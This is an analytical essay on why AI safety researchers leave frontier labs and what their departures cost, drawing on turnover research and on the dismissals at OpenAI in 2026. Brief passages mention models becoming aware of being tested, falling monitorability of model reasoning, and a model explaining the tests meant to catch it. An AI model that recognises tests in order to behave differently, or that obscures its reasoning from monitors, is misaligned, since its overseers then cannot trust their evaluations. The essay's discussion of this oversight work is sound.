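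Shares also affect when people leave. Employees typically earn them in instalments over several years, and at a private company they often have to wait for a chance to sell. An unhappy researcher may therefore stay for months after losing an argument, while a contented one may leave soon after selling. Public offerings also bring changes in senior management. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that OpenAI replaced the head of its revenue organisation in the same summer that it lost several safety leaders and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. If sales and safety executives leave at the same time, preparation for investors may explain some of the departures in both groups.

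Reorganisation can lead safety staff to leave without any dispute over a model. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke left as OpenAI merged safety with research. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on policy, cited his departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team among her reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

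Researchers can also raise money to start their own companies. Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Nolan reported that David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left to found a start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round.

Burnout is the hardest of these causes to observe, because few people announce it. It also overlaps with disputes over release. David Robinson, for example, complained that OpenAI's staff were always sprinting, describing both a danger to the public and an exhausting job.

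Most people probably leave for several reasons at once. Five current and former Google DeepMind employees told Fortune that people left there because of cash offers, sinking morale, frustration with Google's position in the race and the appeal of rivals' shares. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with stricter rules on publishing. A researcher annoyed about a delayed paper may be more willing to take a recruiter's call, and the exit will then look like poaching.

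### Why Sharma and Hitzig left

A public resignation statement may reveal little about any dispute behind it. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, so his resignation in February 2026 clearly counts towards safety turnover, but his reason for leaving is much less clear. *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (Intelligibberish, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen this in himself, in the organisation and in wider society.

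The passage does not mention a specific model, launch or finding. Someone who had lost an argument over a release might have written it, but so might someone who was tired or had come to doubt the value of the work. Sharma may have known of a specific dispute that he was not free to describe.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, was much more specific. In a *New York Times* essay, she objected to the company's advertising plans, which she thought were incompatible with AI that is safe and serves its users. This is a safety concern in a broad sense, since advertisers would pay to influence people who trust a chatbot. But Hitzig was not on a safety team, and her complaint was about how OpenAI would make money, not how it tested its models or what it disclosed about them.

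*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described the researchers leaving OpenAI and Anthropic that week as people "tasked with building safety guardrails", a description that fits Sharma far better than Hitzig. Counting both as safety resignations would suggest a pattern that neither case supports well.

### A test for linking an exit to a dispute

Four kinds of evidence can link an exit to a dispute over release or disclosure. The most valuable is a record of the dispute from before the exit, such as an order to withdraw a paper, because people may reinterpret old disagreements after they leave. The reason that the former employee or the company gives for the exit helps if it identifies a decision or practice. Corroboration can come from documents, other people with direct knowledge, or an opponent who concedes the point. Timing is the weakest evidence, because most exits from a company that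 launches products all year will fall close to a launch.

The link between a departure and a dispute is strong if the record, the stated reason and the corroboration all point to the dispute. It is moderate if there is either a record or a specific stated reason, with some support from the other evidence. It is weak if it rests on one thin piece of evidence or if the known conflict was mainly about something else.

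Leike's case shows why the subject of a dispute matters. Other people supported his complaint about computing power, which is strong evidence of a dispute over resources but weak evidence of one over a release. Sutskever had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, according to Nolan (2025), although he reportedly helped to drive Altman's brief removal in 2023. Nolan also covered the departure of Steven Adler, an OpenAI safety researcher who called the race to AGI a risky gamble. John Schulman, another leaver on Kokotajlo's list, gave a career reason for moving to Anthropic, according to *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Achiam told staff that no single incident led him to leave, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

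| Who | Dispute on record before the exit | Timing | Reason given | Corroboration | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Order to withdraw a paper | Two weeks later | The paper's review, among other complaints | Google confirms the main events | Strong |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google | Public criticism of research review | Under three months after Gebru's exit | Google: removing data; her union feared retaliation | Mitchell acknowledges searching her emails | Moderate |
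| Founders of Anthropic, OpenAI | None over a particular release | No clear trigger | How carefully and honestly to build AI | Little; OpenAI described a friendly split | Weak |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI | Alleged leaks | Unclear | OpenAI: leaking | Little | Weak |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, OpenAI | No specific decision | No clear trigger | Kokotajlo: lost trust in leaders | They later criticised OpenAI together | Weak |
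| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Yes, over computing power | Day after GPT-4o's launch | Company priorities | Several people, on computing power | Weak |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | His own account only | No clear trigger | Publishing limits, among other reasons | Kokotajlo made a similar complaint | Moderate |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | None known | No clear trigger | The race to AGI | Others share the general worry | Weak |
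| Safety executive, OpenAI | Opposition to erotica on ChatGPT | After the objection | OpenAI: sex discrimination, which the executive denies | Press report of the objection | Moderate |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | None known | No clear trigger | Unspecified pressures | None known | Weak |
| Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | None known | Five weeks after METR's report | By their accounts, contact with outside groups | OpenAI agrees that the issue was sensitive information | Moderate |
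| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | None known | Same week as Korbak and Balesni | By her account, access to an inbox | OpenAI alleges mishandled information | Weak |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | None over a particular launch | Same week as a cancelled launch | Pace of launches | Achiam shares the main concern | Moderate |
| Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Rosie Campbell, Andrea Vallone, Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI | None known over release or disclosure | Some left during reorganisations | Varied or not public | None known | None known |
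| Samy Bengio, Google (comparison) | Indirect, through his team | Four months after Gebru's exit | Other opportunities | Gebru considered him an ally | Weak |
| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI (comparison) | Reported tension over research | No clear trigger | Pressure to act as an advocate | Unnamed insiders; OpenAI denies it | Moderate |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI (comparison) | None known over release or disclosure | During plans for advertising | Advertising | Not needed for this reason | None known |
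| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic (comparison) | None known over release or disclosure | After the Hugging Face breach | The race to superintelligence | Senior colleagues share the worry | None known |

The table covers 23 people, leaving out Anthropic's founders and the comparison cases. Seven of them, or 30 per cent, have a moderate or strong link to a dispute over release or disclosure. Adding the seven other people Goldman named, who have no known link to such a dispute, lowers the share to seven out of 30, or 23 per cent.

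Neither percentage is a good estimate for safety staff in general. Journalists are more likely to report an exit that involves a dispute, which inflates the share, but confidentiality agreements and vague farewell messages hide some disputes, which lowers it. A broader definition would also change the result. If disagreements over computing power and company priorities counted, Leike's case would move from weak to strong, and Kokotajlo's would become at least moderate.

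## What knowledge a safety team loses when people leave

A company loses much the same knowledge whether a safety researcher leaves over a blocked paper or for a better salary. The reason for leaving matters mainly because it affects whether there is time for a handover. How much colleagues can save also depends on whether the knowledge was written down, in the person's head or in their dealings with other people.

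### Four kinds of knowledge

Written knowledge is the easiest to keep. A safety team's code, test questions, results and draft reports stay on company servers when their author leaves. But a folder of 40 test scripts is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which version produced the published result, or that one script has a bug everybody works around. A departing colleague can label the scripts in an afternoon, but not after a sudden dismissal. If the company suspects the dismissed employee of mishandling information, it may also lock the account while it investigates, and then colleagues cannot reach unfinished drafts.

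Tacit skill is the ability to do something well without being able to explain fully how. An experienced tester may read a few hundred of a model's transcripts and sense that it is holding back or has recognised the test. A checklist can capture some of this skill, but people mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it. In a month's handover, a successor might run one full set of tests under supervision and pick up part of it. If the tester is dismissed and leaves the same day, colleagues keep only what they had already learned.

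Staff also need to know who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. OpenAI had trouble with this in 2026 even though no one had left. Early warnings about its agents apparently did not reach the people who could act on them. Someone who is leaving can write down most of this knowledge in an hour, as a list of names with a note on what to ask each person, so a short handover is especially useful here. Without the list, colleagues have to ask around, and may not realise there is anyone to ask.

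Trusted relationships with outsiders are the hardest to hand over. An outside evaluator is more likely to share a tentative concern with an employee who has kept confidences and answered difficult questions honestly. Before a planned departure, that employee can introduce a successor and join the first few calls, which transfers some of the trust. After a dismissal, the evaluator may learn of the change from the news. The successor then has no history with the evaluator, and has good reason to be guarded if the previous contact lost the job over dealings with that evaluator.

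Dismissal also tends to make it harder to get help later. People who left on good terms will often take a call about old code six months later, but a dismissed employee may refuse, and lawyers on both sides may advise against any contact. The company can still be right to cut off access at once and lose the knowledge a handover would have passed on, because a month's handover would give someone it suspects of leaking another month with secret material.

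### What four people who left OpenAI knew

Most of what David Robinson produced at OpenAI was written, and much of it is public. A successor can read the 12 launch reports he oversaw and the safety framework whose drafting he reportedly led. It would be harder to find out which test results the testers distrusted, or which thresholds the drafters considered and rejected. That knowledge matters when the rules don't clearly cover a new model and someone has to decide what they were meant to do.

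Because Robinson resigned, he had a chance to prepare a handover. Other people also worked on the same documents, though probably few of them had been at the company as long.

OpenAI presumably has records of the experiments Tomek Korbak completed there on the drop in monitorability in the Astra models. But researchers seldom write up the hunches that led nowhere, so a successor could spend weeks retesting them.

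As METR's technical contact, Korbak also needed the investigators' trust. In a letter published after their dismissal, he and his colleagues called close communication with outsiders essential to building trust in such a sensitive inquiry. OpenAI could name a new contact the same day, but that person would have to rebuild the trust. The outside investigators had published their report about five weeks before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, so any damage would mainly affect the next investigation.

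Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, so the company may still have another leader who knows the work. Much of the reasoning in a safety case should also be written down. Wang's judgement about when evidence is too weak to support a claim would be harder to replace, as would the knowledge of how a government evaluator works that she gained at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Mikita Balesni brought unusual experience to OpenAI's alignment evaluations. The letter describes him as one of the first people to notice that AI systems were becoming aware of being tested, a problem that OpenAI faced again with GPT-6 Astra. He also held talks with other companies about monitorability, and his counterparts had to trust that he wasn't using the talks to gain an advantage. A replacement who inherits his notes would still have to earn that trust.

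When two people know the same subject, one can normally cover for the other. Korbak and Balesni both worked on monitorability and on the Hugging Face investigation. Before joining OpenAI, they and Wang had also started a cross-industry position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, and two of the three were its lead authors. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni together, so it lost both people when either one could have explained much of the work.

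Nobody has published a measurement of the damage. The three described their own jobs and had reason to stress their importance. OpenAI presumably employs other people who understand monitorability. To measure the loss, the company would have to compare how long particular tests took, and how often staff had to repeat or abandon them, before and after October 2026. It would then have to separate the effect of the dismissals from that of the summer's reorganisation.

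### A model of organisational forgetting

Management researchers have a standard equation for the way an organisation gains and loses knowledge:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the start of month t. The organisation's output in the previous month, q(t−1), stands in for new experience. Lambda (λ), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of old knowledge that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing, and its knowledge grows with its total output to date.

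The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safety team completes ten evaluations a month and λ is 0.95. The stock settles at q divided by 1 − λ, which is 200, because at that level the 5 per cent that the team forgets each month equals the ten units it gains. The equation has no term for departures, but lowering λ for a single month can represent several people leaving. Assume that λ falls to 0.90 for a planned exit with a good handover and to 0.80 for abrupt dismissals, then returns to 0.95, and that output stays at ten throughout.

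| Stock of knowledge | Nobody leaves | Planned exit | Abrupt dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the departures | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| After 1 month | 200 | 190 | 170 |
| After 7 months | 200 | 193 | 178 |
| After 13 months | 200 | 195 | 184 |

The 170 is 0.80 × 200 + 10. After that first month the gap closes by 5 per cent a month, so it takes more than a year to halve. A team that forgets slowly takes longer to recover, because the knowledge it lost would have stayed useful for a long time.

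Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple made this approach well known with a 1990 study of American shipyards in the Second World War. The yards built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, so researchers could compare their output month by month. Argote and her colleagues concluded that knowledge gained from experience faded quickly. If λ were 0.75, for example, a yard that stopped building would keep only about 3 per cent of its knowledge after a year.

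Better data later weakened that conclusion. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships each yard built. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none.

Some of the learning was doubtful too. An earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997), examined Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker there rose impressively, but investment in equipment also rose and quality fell. The ships became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews.

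A safety team that counts completed evaluations could make the same mistake. If testers rush, q goes up and the team appears to know more, although it has learned less from each test. The equation also treats all knowledge as interchangeable, so it cannot represent the loss of the only person who understands a particular test. It is useful for thinking about how long a loss might last, but the shipyard data do not give a value of λ for an AI company.

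### The cost in working hours

Departures also reduce the working time a team has, and this loss is easier to count. If five people leave an imaginary team of 20 who each do 150 hours of useful work a month, the team loses 750 of its 3,000 monthly hours.

If the exits are abrupt, the posts stay empty for four months. The replacements then work at half speed, on average, for six months, and each takes up 20 hours a month of a colleague's time. If the exits are planned, the company can start looking two months earlier, so the posts stay empty for two months. Each leaver also spends 40 hours explaining the job to a colleague, which shortens the replacement's training by a month. In both cases, interviewing takes 360 hours of the remaining 15 people's time.

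| Hours lost | Abrupt exits | Planned exits |
|---|---|---|
| Empty posts | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Interviewing | 360 | 360 |
| Handover, counting both people | 0 | 400 |
| New staff working below full speed | 2,250 | 1,875 |
| Mentors' time | 600 | 500 |
| Total | 6,210 | 4,635 |

The abrupt exits reduce the team's working hours by 21 per cent over ten months, a loss of nearly three and a half years of one person's work. Planning the exits reduces that loss by about a quarter. The shortage continues after the posts are filled. In the fifth month after the abrupt exits, the team has 20 members again but does only 84 per cent of its usual work, because the new staff work more slowly and mentoring them takes up their colleagues' time.

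The total does not show the large differences between tasks. If two of the five were the only people who could run a certain biology test, the team might lose that test for months while its overall hours looked tolerable. A fixed launch date makes this worse because someone then has to choose which tests to shorten.

*How Costly is Turnover?* (Kuhn and Yu, 2019) measured several of these costs in 118 menswear shops, most of them in Guangdong, China. Each shop had a sales team of two to seven people. The owner did not dismiss sales staff, and everyone who resigned had to give two weeks' notice. Kuhn and Yu had daily sales figures, so they could see exactly when a departure began to hurt sales.

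The study found four drops in sales, each responsible for about a quarter of the loss. The first came around the time the person gave notice, when colleagues began helping to recruit a replacement. The second came just before the person left, as effort slackened. Sales fell again while the post was empty and once more after the replacement started. Almost two-thirds of the loss came before the person left.

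The total cost of each departure was modest, equivalent to 63 days of one worker's wages. Kuhn and Yu attributed this largely to preparation, since the notice period gave the company time to hire. Only a quarter of departures left a shop short of staff. But even newcomers with experience in the company and the trade lowered a team's sales when they arrived, which suggests that colleagues needed time to learn to work together.

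The shops had no abrupt exits for comparison, so the study cannot show how much the notice period reduced the loss. It suggests that the loss from the imaginary safety team's planned exits would be somewhat larger than the table allows, because people who are about to leave may not work at full effort. On the other hand, a menswear salesperson must be far easier to replace within two weeks than someone who evaluates frontier AI models.

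### Why average effects are small, and when they grow

Research on other industries is less alarming than the stories of departing AI researchers. Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* and found an average correlation of −.03 between turnover and organisational performance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so by Boudreau's reading, turnover accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in profits.

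The correlation was stronger for managers (−.08) and for measures of quality and safety (−.12), but even a correlation of −.12 accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation. Such studies measure safety by things like accident rates, so the figure does not transfer directly to AI.

*Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined a larger set of studies. Across 121 of them, the correlation between turnover and overall performance was −.04. The correlation was stronger for service quality (−.22) and innovation (−.23), which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in each. Innovation is probably the closest of these measures to safety research, because safety researchers often have to invent a test for a behaviour that nobody has seen before.

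Three meta-analyses from 2013 examined the link between staff turnover and performance, but they drew on quite different evidence. Only 29 studies appeared in all three, while more than 90 appeared in just one. In one of the three, Park and Shaw found that the strength of the link depended on the type of turnover. An average that combines resignations, dismissals and mass layoffs can therefore hide a real difference between them.

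The averages are so low for several reasons. Profit depends on prices, competitors and many other things besides staff, so turnover can seriously damage a team without visibly affecting profit. Some departures help, because the person was doing the job badly. Companies with high turnover also adapt to it, as the menswear chain did. These averages are also correlations, which can mislead about causes. People may leave a company because it is failing, which would make turnover look more harmful than it is.

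The way a company organises its work also affects how much turnover harms it. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, studied 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced in stores that tolerated deviations from standard procedures, but higher turnover did no harm in stores whose managers insisted on them.

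Ton and Huckman limited their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks. Part of a safety team's work fits that description. If the team has a fixed set of questions about making dangerous chemicals, with written rules for scoring the answers, a competent newcomer can run the test. But nobody can write a procedure for finding out why a new model's reasoning has become harder to follow until someone has worked out the answer.

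For work of the second kind, studies of inventors are more informative. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used American tax and patent records to study what happens to inventors when a collaborator dies. They identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and matched each with a living inventor who had the same birth year and number of patent applications. They then compared the two groups' surviving collaborators, about 14,000 people for one group and 13,000 for the other.

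Eight years after a collaborator's death, the surviving inventors were earning 4 per cent less than the comparison group, and their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, were down by 15 per cent. The researchers ruled out disruption to the whole company as the cause by looking at co-workers who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor. The effect was larger where two people had worked together more intensively, and it seemed to come from experience they had built up over several projects rather than from an unusually good match at the start.

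This helps explain how losses can be small on average but large for a few people. When a researcher leaves, most of the company may notice nothing, while two or three close collaborators are less productive for years. The study probably gives an upper limit for ordinary resignations, since someone who dies can't hand over work or answer questions later. In that respect, a death is more like an abrupt dismissal. Patents are also an imperfect guide to safety research, much of which produces nothing a company would want to patent.

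Collaborators can avoid much of this loss by leaving together. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But past collaborators often moved to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI as a group, would have kept the benefit of having worked together, which OpenAI lost.

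### The case that the loss is small

Departures may improve a safety team. A newcomer might ask why the team still runs a test that every model now passes, which the person who designed it might not think to ask. In *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover*, Zubanov and Shakina (2023) model turnover as disrupting work but also letting a company find people who suit the job better. Depending on the size of each effect, performance can fall steadily as turnover rises, or the relationship can curve in either direction.

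Some evidence suggests that a certain amount of turnover helps. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) used data from 30 divisions of a single agency and found an inverted U for highly standardised tasks, meaning that performance improved with some turnover and worsened with too much. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg also reported a curve, based on 35 studies, which they thought might be an inverted U. But their result was tiny, and its positive sign would normally indicate harm that levels off or reverses at high turnover rather than an inverted U. Their figure for innovation also counts against the idea that new staff reliably bring new ideas, although struggling companies may both innovate less and lose more people.

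A stronger argument is that knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. Someone who spent 2024 learning the quirks of one model may know little of use about its successor two years later. The forgetting model represents this fast ageing with a low λ. If λ is normally 0.80 instead of 0.95, a team makes up half of a sudden loss in about three months, because it would soon have had to replace most of that knowledge anyway.

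Some of what safety staff know remains useful after a model is replaced. An employee who has been through 12 launches knows which results tend to arrive late and which assurances from other teams to check. An evaluator's trust in a contact also continues after the company releases a new system. Rapid progress therefore reduces the harm from losing someone who knew a particular model well, but does much less to offset the loss of someone who knew how the company behaves under pressure.

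AI tools can recover some of what former staff knew. A model with access to a team's code, messages and test results can explain an old script, find the discussion where the team chose a threshold, and rewrite a test that no longer runs. This work could once have taken a new employee weeks. If the dismissed researchers' messages and experiments remain on OpenAI's servers, colleagues may be able to use AI to reconstruct a good part of the researchers' technical work.

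Staff can't use an AI model to recover a conversation that nobody recorded, and its account of why an experienced tester distrusted a result would only be a guess. Safety teams also have a problem that most other users of AI models don't. If they ask their company's own model to explain the tests meant to catch it misbehaving, someone has to judge whether the explanation is right, and the people best able to do that may have left.

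A competent successor with good tools should catch up within weeks on standard tests and well-kept code. Such a quick recovery is much less likely in research into new kinds of misbehaviour or in relationships with outside evaluators. A company in OpenAI's position after October 2026 would therefore be unlikely to lose its general ability to test models. It would more plausibly have delays and blind spots in a few areas, and outsiders would have trouble seeing them.

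### Limiting the loss

Good documentation records reasons as well as instructions. For each important test, a team can write down why it chose the threshold, what it tried that did not work, and which results it considers unreliable. Someone who didn't design the test should then try to run it from the document alone, because writers rarely notice what they have left out. A team hurrying towards a launch may not have time for this. The document would also be a detailed guide to the weaknesses in the company's safeguards, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

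Overlapping roles help preserve skills that can't be written down. Two people can share responsibility for each critical test, and each outside evaluator can have two regular contacts. The inventor study suggests that only naming a deputy won't achieve much, since the value came from working together on real projects. Overlap is expensive, however, and it fails if both people leave at once, as Korbak and Balesni did. Choosing the second person from another team helps, because that person is less likely to be caught up in the same dispute or reorganisation.

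Outside evaluators will also depend less on a single employee if they have their own access to the company's systems. According to Korbak and colleagues, Sam Altman publicly committed on 12 September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. If OpenAI keeps this commitment, a change of contact at the company should disrupt the next investigation less than it would have disrupted the last one.

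A handover works best when the successor starts before the leaver goes, so that they can do part of the job together. The menswear chain managed this often enough that newcomers did much of their settling in while the leaver was still there. Frontier labs would need a longer overlap, ideally covering one full round of testing. For Robinson's job, that would have meant working together on at least one safety report.

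A company can still arrange a limited handover after dismissing someone. It can end the person's access to its systems and pay them for a few weeks to answer written questions, with a lawyer reading the replies if necessary. The former employee may well refuse, particularly if the dismissal seemed unjust, and the company may not trust the answers. It is safer to find gaps in the team's shared knowledge while everyone is still on good terms. One cheap method is for each specialist to take two weeks' holiday without checking messages while the team records every task that stops.

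## What departures do to the staff who remain

A departure can change how colleagues behave even if they lose no knowledge. They may start looking for other jobs, stay and complain more loudly, or decide that complaining isn't safe. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people choose between leaving and complaining when a company or other organisation gets worse.

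### Exit and voice

Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but seldom learn what. Voice is more informative, but it takes effort and can make enemies. Loyal members put off leaving, so voice has more time to work.

Hirschman thought that easy exit often weakened voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they competed with lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, and their managers could tolerate the lost revenue.

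A safety team could decline in the same way. The person who minds most about a rushed test will probably object first, and may also be the first to resign if nothing changes. Suppose three people on a team of ten are willing to object during a launch review, and each has a 40 per cent chance of noticing and raising a given problem. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will raise it 78 per cent of the time. If two of the three resign, the team loses a fifth of its staff, but the chance that someone raises the problem falls by about half, to 40 per cent.

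On the other hand, managers have more reason to listen to someone who could leave. Hirschman therefore thought voice worked best when exit was possible but not so attractive that people left without complaining first.

*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tested part of this theory on tweets to major American airlines. Passengers complained more when service got worse, and the effect was strongest where one airline dominated. By this reasoning, safety researchers should complain a good deal before leaving, because few employers offer work on the most capable models. But unlike a passenger tweeting about a late flight, an employee who complains may lose their job.

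### When a threat to leave works

Executives who care only about cost will grant a staff member's request if p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that refusal makes the person leave, L is the cost of losing them, and C is the cost of granting the request.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a biology specialist threatens to quit unless a company does more testing before a release. Losing the specialist would cost the company $3 million, and executives see a 20 per cent chance of it, so the expected loss is $600,000. It makes financial sense for them to agree to two more days of testing if that costs $200,000, but not to a month's delay that costs $50 million. The expected cost of losing a single researcher will usually be far less than the cost of missing a launch date.

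A threat to leave carries more weight when it comes from a large group. In 2023, OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Sam Altman and threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and he was back within days. Nearly all of the company's employees had signed, and Microsoft was offering them jobs. A safety team of 20 could not apply this kind of pressure without the engineers who build and run the models.

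When safety staff leave one at a time and executives believe they can replace them quickly, the loss of critics probably matters more than the threat to leave. That threat is more effective when few people can do the job and a launch depends on it. The company must also believe that the person would stay if it gave in, so someone who has clearly decided to leave has little leverage.

Threats to resign also lose force if staff never act on them. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. The administration could treat such an official as its resident devil's advocate, whose objections everybody expected and could safely discount. A head of safety who objects to every launch and then helps with it could end up in the same position.

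### Turnover contagion

People often decide whether to leave a job partly by watching what their colleagues do, a pattern management researchers call turnover contagion. Changing jobs is risky and hard to judge in advance, so a colleague's job hunt makes leaving seem more realistic.

Felps, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Turnover Contagion*, tested the idea on 8,663 employees of an American company that ran golf courses, private clubs and resorts. They measured job embeddedness, which covers how well a job and its location suit a person, how many ties they have there, and what they would give up by leaving. They then tracked the employees for 18 months, during which about 23 per cent resigned.

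Employees were more likely to resign if colleagues in their department were less embedded, even after the researchers controlled for each employee's own embeddedness, job satisfaction, age and length of service, and for local unemployment. The standardised coefficient for colleagues' embeddedness was −0.16, compared with −0.09 for the employee's own. On the usual interpretation, a fall of one standard deviation in colleagues' embeddedness would raise the chance of resigning from 23 to about 26 per cent. Age and length of service had much stronger effects.

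A second study covered 234 employees at 45 branches of a bank in the American Midwest, 60 of whom resigned within two years. The researchers also asked about ten kinds of job hunting, such as revising a CV or going to an interview. Employees were more likely to resign from branches with more job hunting. When the researchers controlled for this job hunting, the coefficient for colleagues' embeddedness shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. This fits their explanation that people pick up the idea of leaving from colleagues who are looking for other jobs.

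But 60 resignations is a small number to spread across 45 branches. A bad manager could also drive a whole branch to look for other jobs without anyone copying anyone else. Still, *The turnover contagion process*, a later review, calls the evidence that turnover leads to more turnover abundant.

Safety staff at a frontier lab may stay because they have unsold shares, close colleagues and a belief that the company takes their work seriously. When a close colleague resigns, they have one less reason to stay, and a resignation in protest may also weaken that belief, though their shares still give them a reason to remain. In the clearest example of one safety departure contributing to another, Rosie Campbell named Miles Brundage's departure among her reasons for leaving OpenAI.

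The wave of departures from OpenAI in 2024 resembles contagion, in which some departures prompt others, but a shared grievance could also explain it. If a company refuses a team the computing power it needs, every member has the same reason to leave. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether a leaver's close collaborators resigned sooner than teammates who had faced the same refusals but rarely worked with that person.

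The effects of dismissals are harder to predict from this research because Felps and colleagues counted only people who chose to leave. A colleague's dismissal does not suggest that there are better jobs elsewhere, but it may make the remaining staff angry enough to resign, or it may make them careful.

### Why staff keep quiet

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85 per cent had at least once felt unable to raise something important with a boss. The most common reason was fear that they would be seen as troublemakers or complainers and damage relationships they valued. Some thought that speaking up would achieve nothing, and others feared punishment.

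Forty interviews can't show how common silence is, and the interviewees worked in ordinary businesses. But their reasons for staying silent could plausibly apply to a safety team too. A tester who wants to delay a launch may have to disappoint friends who have worked on it for months. A company's promise not to punish anyone may not remove that pressure.

Safety can suffer as much when staff stay but keep quiet as when they resign. If all three critics on the imaginary team stay but each becomes half as likely to raise the problem, the chance that at least one of them does falls from 78 to 49 per cent. An executive who looked only at headcount would miss this change.

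### The alleged chilling effect at OpenAI

After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, the three said that a chilling effect had begun. In their letter, they recalled that staff had been able to disagree openly and that OpenAI had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. If conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

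They blamed both the dismissals and the abrupt, public way the company had handled them. Wang wrote on X that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. None of them answered NPR's requests for an interview, so their account comes from the letter and their own posts.

In an internal memo, OpenAI denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns, but this addresses only part of what staff fear. An employee may believe the denial and still wonder whether answering an evaluator's question counts as raising a concern or as mishandling information. OpenAI's explanation gives staff a reason to be careful with outsiders. The company presumably wants them to be careful with secrets, but it does harm when they also hold back things they are allowed to share. The clear written rules that the three researchers asked for would help with this whether or not OpenAI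 was right to dismiss them.

There is little direct evidence about the people still at OpenAI. No survey of them appears to be public, and no current employee appears to have said publicly that the dismissals silenced them. Frightened employees would be unlikely to come forward, so this silence is hard to interpret. The three had a motive to describe the damage as serious, though they also seem to have kept in touch with former colleagues.

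Forlini reported that staff were still arguing about the dismissals inside the company a week later, so they were not too frightened to discuss the subject. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, joined the public debate about David Robinson's resignation essay that month. But arguing with colleagues or discussing the history of aviation in public is much safer than telling an evaluator about an embarrassing test result.

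OpenAI could look for a chilling effect in its own records by comparing, before and after October 2026, how many concerns staff raised, how many they raised anonymously, and how long they took to answer evaluators' questions. The number of concerns should also rise in months with more incidents, so comparing teams that had worked closely with the three researchers to teams that had not would be more informative than a simple count. An anonymous survey could also describe a realistic case and ask employees what they would do, which may get franker answers than asking whether they are afraid.

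### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Two months before the dismissals, many OpenAI employees signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

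Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers when the letter came out on 28 July, and the total soon reached 1,171. The dismissed researchers counted 394 signers at OpenAI. The signers asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, though NPR later described the letter as a call for a slowdown.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic needed little courage to sign the letter, because they were agreeing with their bosses. Both companies officially endorsed it, as Stan reported, and the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen.

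Some signers went further in personal comments, though only 76 of the 1,171 had left one. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who worked on misalignment there, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models. These are frank statements from people who could lose their jobs, but they criticise competition in general and do not accuse OpenAI of a particular mistake.

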